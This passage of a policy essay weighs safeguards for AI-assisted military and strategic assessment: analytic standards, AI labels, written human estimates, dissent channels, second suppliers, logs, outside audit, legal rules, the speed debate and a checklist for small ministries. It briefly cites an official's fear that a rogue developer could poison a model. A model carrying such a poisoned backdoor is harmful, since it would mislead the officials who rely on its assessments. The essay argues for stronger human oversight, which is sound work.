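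The proposal can test the team on smaller questions that do get answers. During an exercise, someone outside the team could plant a false report that half of A's landing ships are in dry dock. The ministry would then record how long the team takes to find the error, and whether every estimate that relied on the report goes back up. It could also compare the Brier scores of the team's first forecasts with those of its revised ones. Later forecasts are easier because the deadline is nearer, so a fair comparison would be with a simple rule that also gets the extra time. Failing these tests would be a good reason to distrust the team. If the team passes, it has shown that it can correct mistakes about ships, which is weak evidence that it could correct a mistake about A's intentions.

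### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic standards | Unnamed sources, unexplained confidence, ignored alternatives | Reviewers' time |
| Labels on AI-written passages | Text that looks checked but isn't | Readers may discount sound passages |
| A human estimate written down first | Reviewers who merely follow the AI | Minutes or hours per question |
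| A standing dissent channel | Doubts that never reach senior staff | Senior attention, protection for dissenters |
| A second supplier | Outages, tampering, loss of access | Testing and connecting everything twice |
| A team that works without AI | Fading skills, and no baseline for comparison | Salaries and slower work |
| Logs | Errors that nobody can trace afterwards | Storage, and many secrets in one place |
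| Outside audit | Faults that the organisation can't or won't see | Security clearances, delay, risk of leaks |

The best-known analytic standard is Directive 203. Its 2015 version requires analysts to consider alternative hypotheses, describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. It also defines probability words, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and co-authors had 15 people use criteria based on the directive to rate 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable, but the average of several was fairly consistent, and the study recommends using at least three. Since a language model will add caveats on request, meeting the standard is weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be.

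Labels have a similar weakness. In a 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe them less, whether they were true or false. Readers therefore can't use a label to identify which passages are wrong. A label might still have prompted someone to open the manifest before aircraft took off towards the Chinese ship. A more useful label would also include who checked the passage and what they checked it against.

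There is better evidence for having people write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice if the software made them think before accepting it, for instance by having them decide first. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, which suggests that a ministry will have to require this step. The task was choosing ingredients for healthier meals, and nobody seems to have published a trial with strategic assessments.

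A dissent channel helps only if the objection reaches the people deciding. The analysts who noticed the changes at Minab wrote them down, but it made no difference. Even an objection that reaches the right people may not change the decision. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement in the same document and turned out to be right, but the invasion went ahead. Such a record at least shows afterwards whose judgement was better, which adds a little to their track record.

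On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of leading models on its most secret networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Having more suppliers protects it if one withdraws or if, as a senior Pentagon official feared, a rogue developer poisons a model. It does much less to protect against errors that the models share. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models accordingly, and eight models without proper testing may be worse than two properly tested ones.

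The case for keeping a team that works without AI comes mainly from other fields. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilot could dull the skills they need in an emergency. A ministry could rotate people through such a team so that everyone stays in practice. The team would also provide a record of how well people do without AI, which Pozniak and Sania want for evaluation.

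Without logs, it may be impossible to answer even simple questions, such as whether AI was used. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether anyone had used Claude for the Minab strike, according to Clubic. Small Wars Journal calls for records of who reviews an output, who may challenge or override it, and what they do when they disagree. Such records would also show whether reviewers ever reject anything. If a reviewer has approved 2,000 outputs in a row, either the system is extremely good or the outputs are not really being reviewed.

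Outside audit is hard to reconcile with secrecy, but it has been done. In 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq, a presidential commission with access to classified files reported that US intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, and it published most of its reasoning. A faster method is for an auditor with a security clearance to check a random sample of logs and publish only the failure rate. If the auditor pulls 60 memos and finds that someone traced the key facts in every one, the ministry probably skips this step in fewer than about 5% of cases, and the public can learn that without seeing any memos. This result would show that the ministry followed its process, but not that its conclusions were right.

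### What the rules require

Among these safeguards, analytic standards have the firmest legal footing. Directive 203 binds US intelligence agencies, and a 2004 law requires the intelligence community to have a process for alternative analysis and a person who hears analysts' complaints about bias. But the directive covers intelligence products, so it may not apply to an AI memo that a planner requests for a general. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the meaning of "appropriate" is open to considerable argument. CNN's legal experts say the law holds commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on AI in the steps before a strike.

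Britain has common standards for government intelligence assessment, including its own scale of probability words, on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a policy on dependable AI that covers governance and assurance. NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including traceability and the ability to switch a system off. These are commitments by governments, and no outside inspector enforces them. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernisation, told Defense One that staff must be able to critique AI output so that they aren't fooled by a false picture. Neither Directive 203 nor NATO's principles require a human estimate in advance, a second supplier or a team that works without AI.

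US legislators are looking at some of the gaps. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators were taking steps to restrict how the Pentagon uses AI, but that important gaps remained. By November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still listing questions for Congress to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress*.

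### The dispute over speed

Officials who want the military to adopt AI faster argue that slow armies lose. Military planners describe combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act, in which the side that finishes first can force the other to react. On this view, a check that takes an hour may lead to deaths on one's own side and gives an advantage to any rival that skips it. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon's approach, think that removing barriers to adoption was long overdue.

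Critics complain that oversight is shrinking while the use of AI grows. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed the Minab strike partly on cuts in civilian-protection staff and the rush to finish the target list. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that the present form of human oversight can't survive at machine speed, but calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements people must keep and to use AI to strengthen oversight as well. Palantir says it has already added AI agents to check one step of the targeting process. This could help, but an agent that relied on the same outdated database would also have missed the school at Minab.

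How much speed matters depends on the decision. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to an approaching missile, so some automation is unavoidable, but B's government has months to decide on a pact. On the memo's figures, the chance of a blockade in any one week is about 0.3%, and a pact would halve it. In the wargames, a blockade is a loss of 100 points and the pact a loss of 5. On that scale, a week's delay loses B about 0.16 points on average, even if the pact works as promised, while signing a useless pact loses 5. A week of checking is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of stopping a useless pact. The need for speed is a reason to prepare checks in advance for urgent decisions, but a poor reason to skip them for slow ones. A ministry that buys one system for both may get used to the faster pace and skip checks it has time for.

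### An order of work for a small organisation

A small foreign ministry or research institute can't pay for eight safeguards. It could start at the top of this list and stop when the money runs out.

1. Before opening the AI, the person responsible writes down a recommendation, a probability and the main reason. This takes ten minutes.
2. Save the prompt, the exact version of the model, the answer and the final decision in one folder, with the name of whoever checked it.
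3. Find the one or two factual claims that would change the advice if they were false, and trace each to a source that the AI didn't supply.
4. Mark AI-written passages, and add "unchecked" wherever that is true.
5. Ask a colleague who really disagrees to attach a page to the memo. The page stays attached all the way up to the minister.
6. Write one memo in ten without AI. Choose it by lot, so that people don't just pick the easy ones.
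7. Every few months, run a past question through a model from another company, to make sure that the organisation could switch if it had to.
8. Once a year, swap a random sample of folders with a similar organisation, leaving out anything secret, and have each side report how often the other skipped steps 1 to 5.
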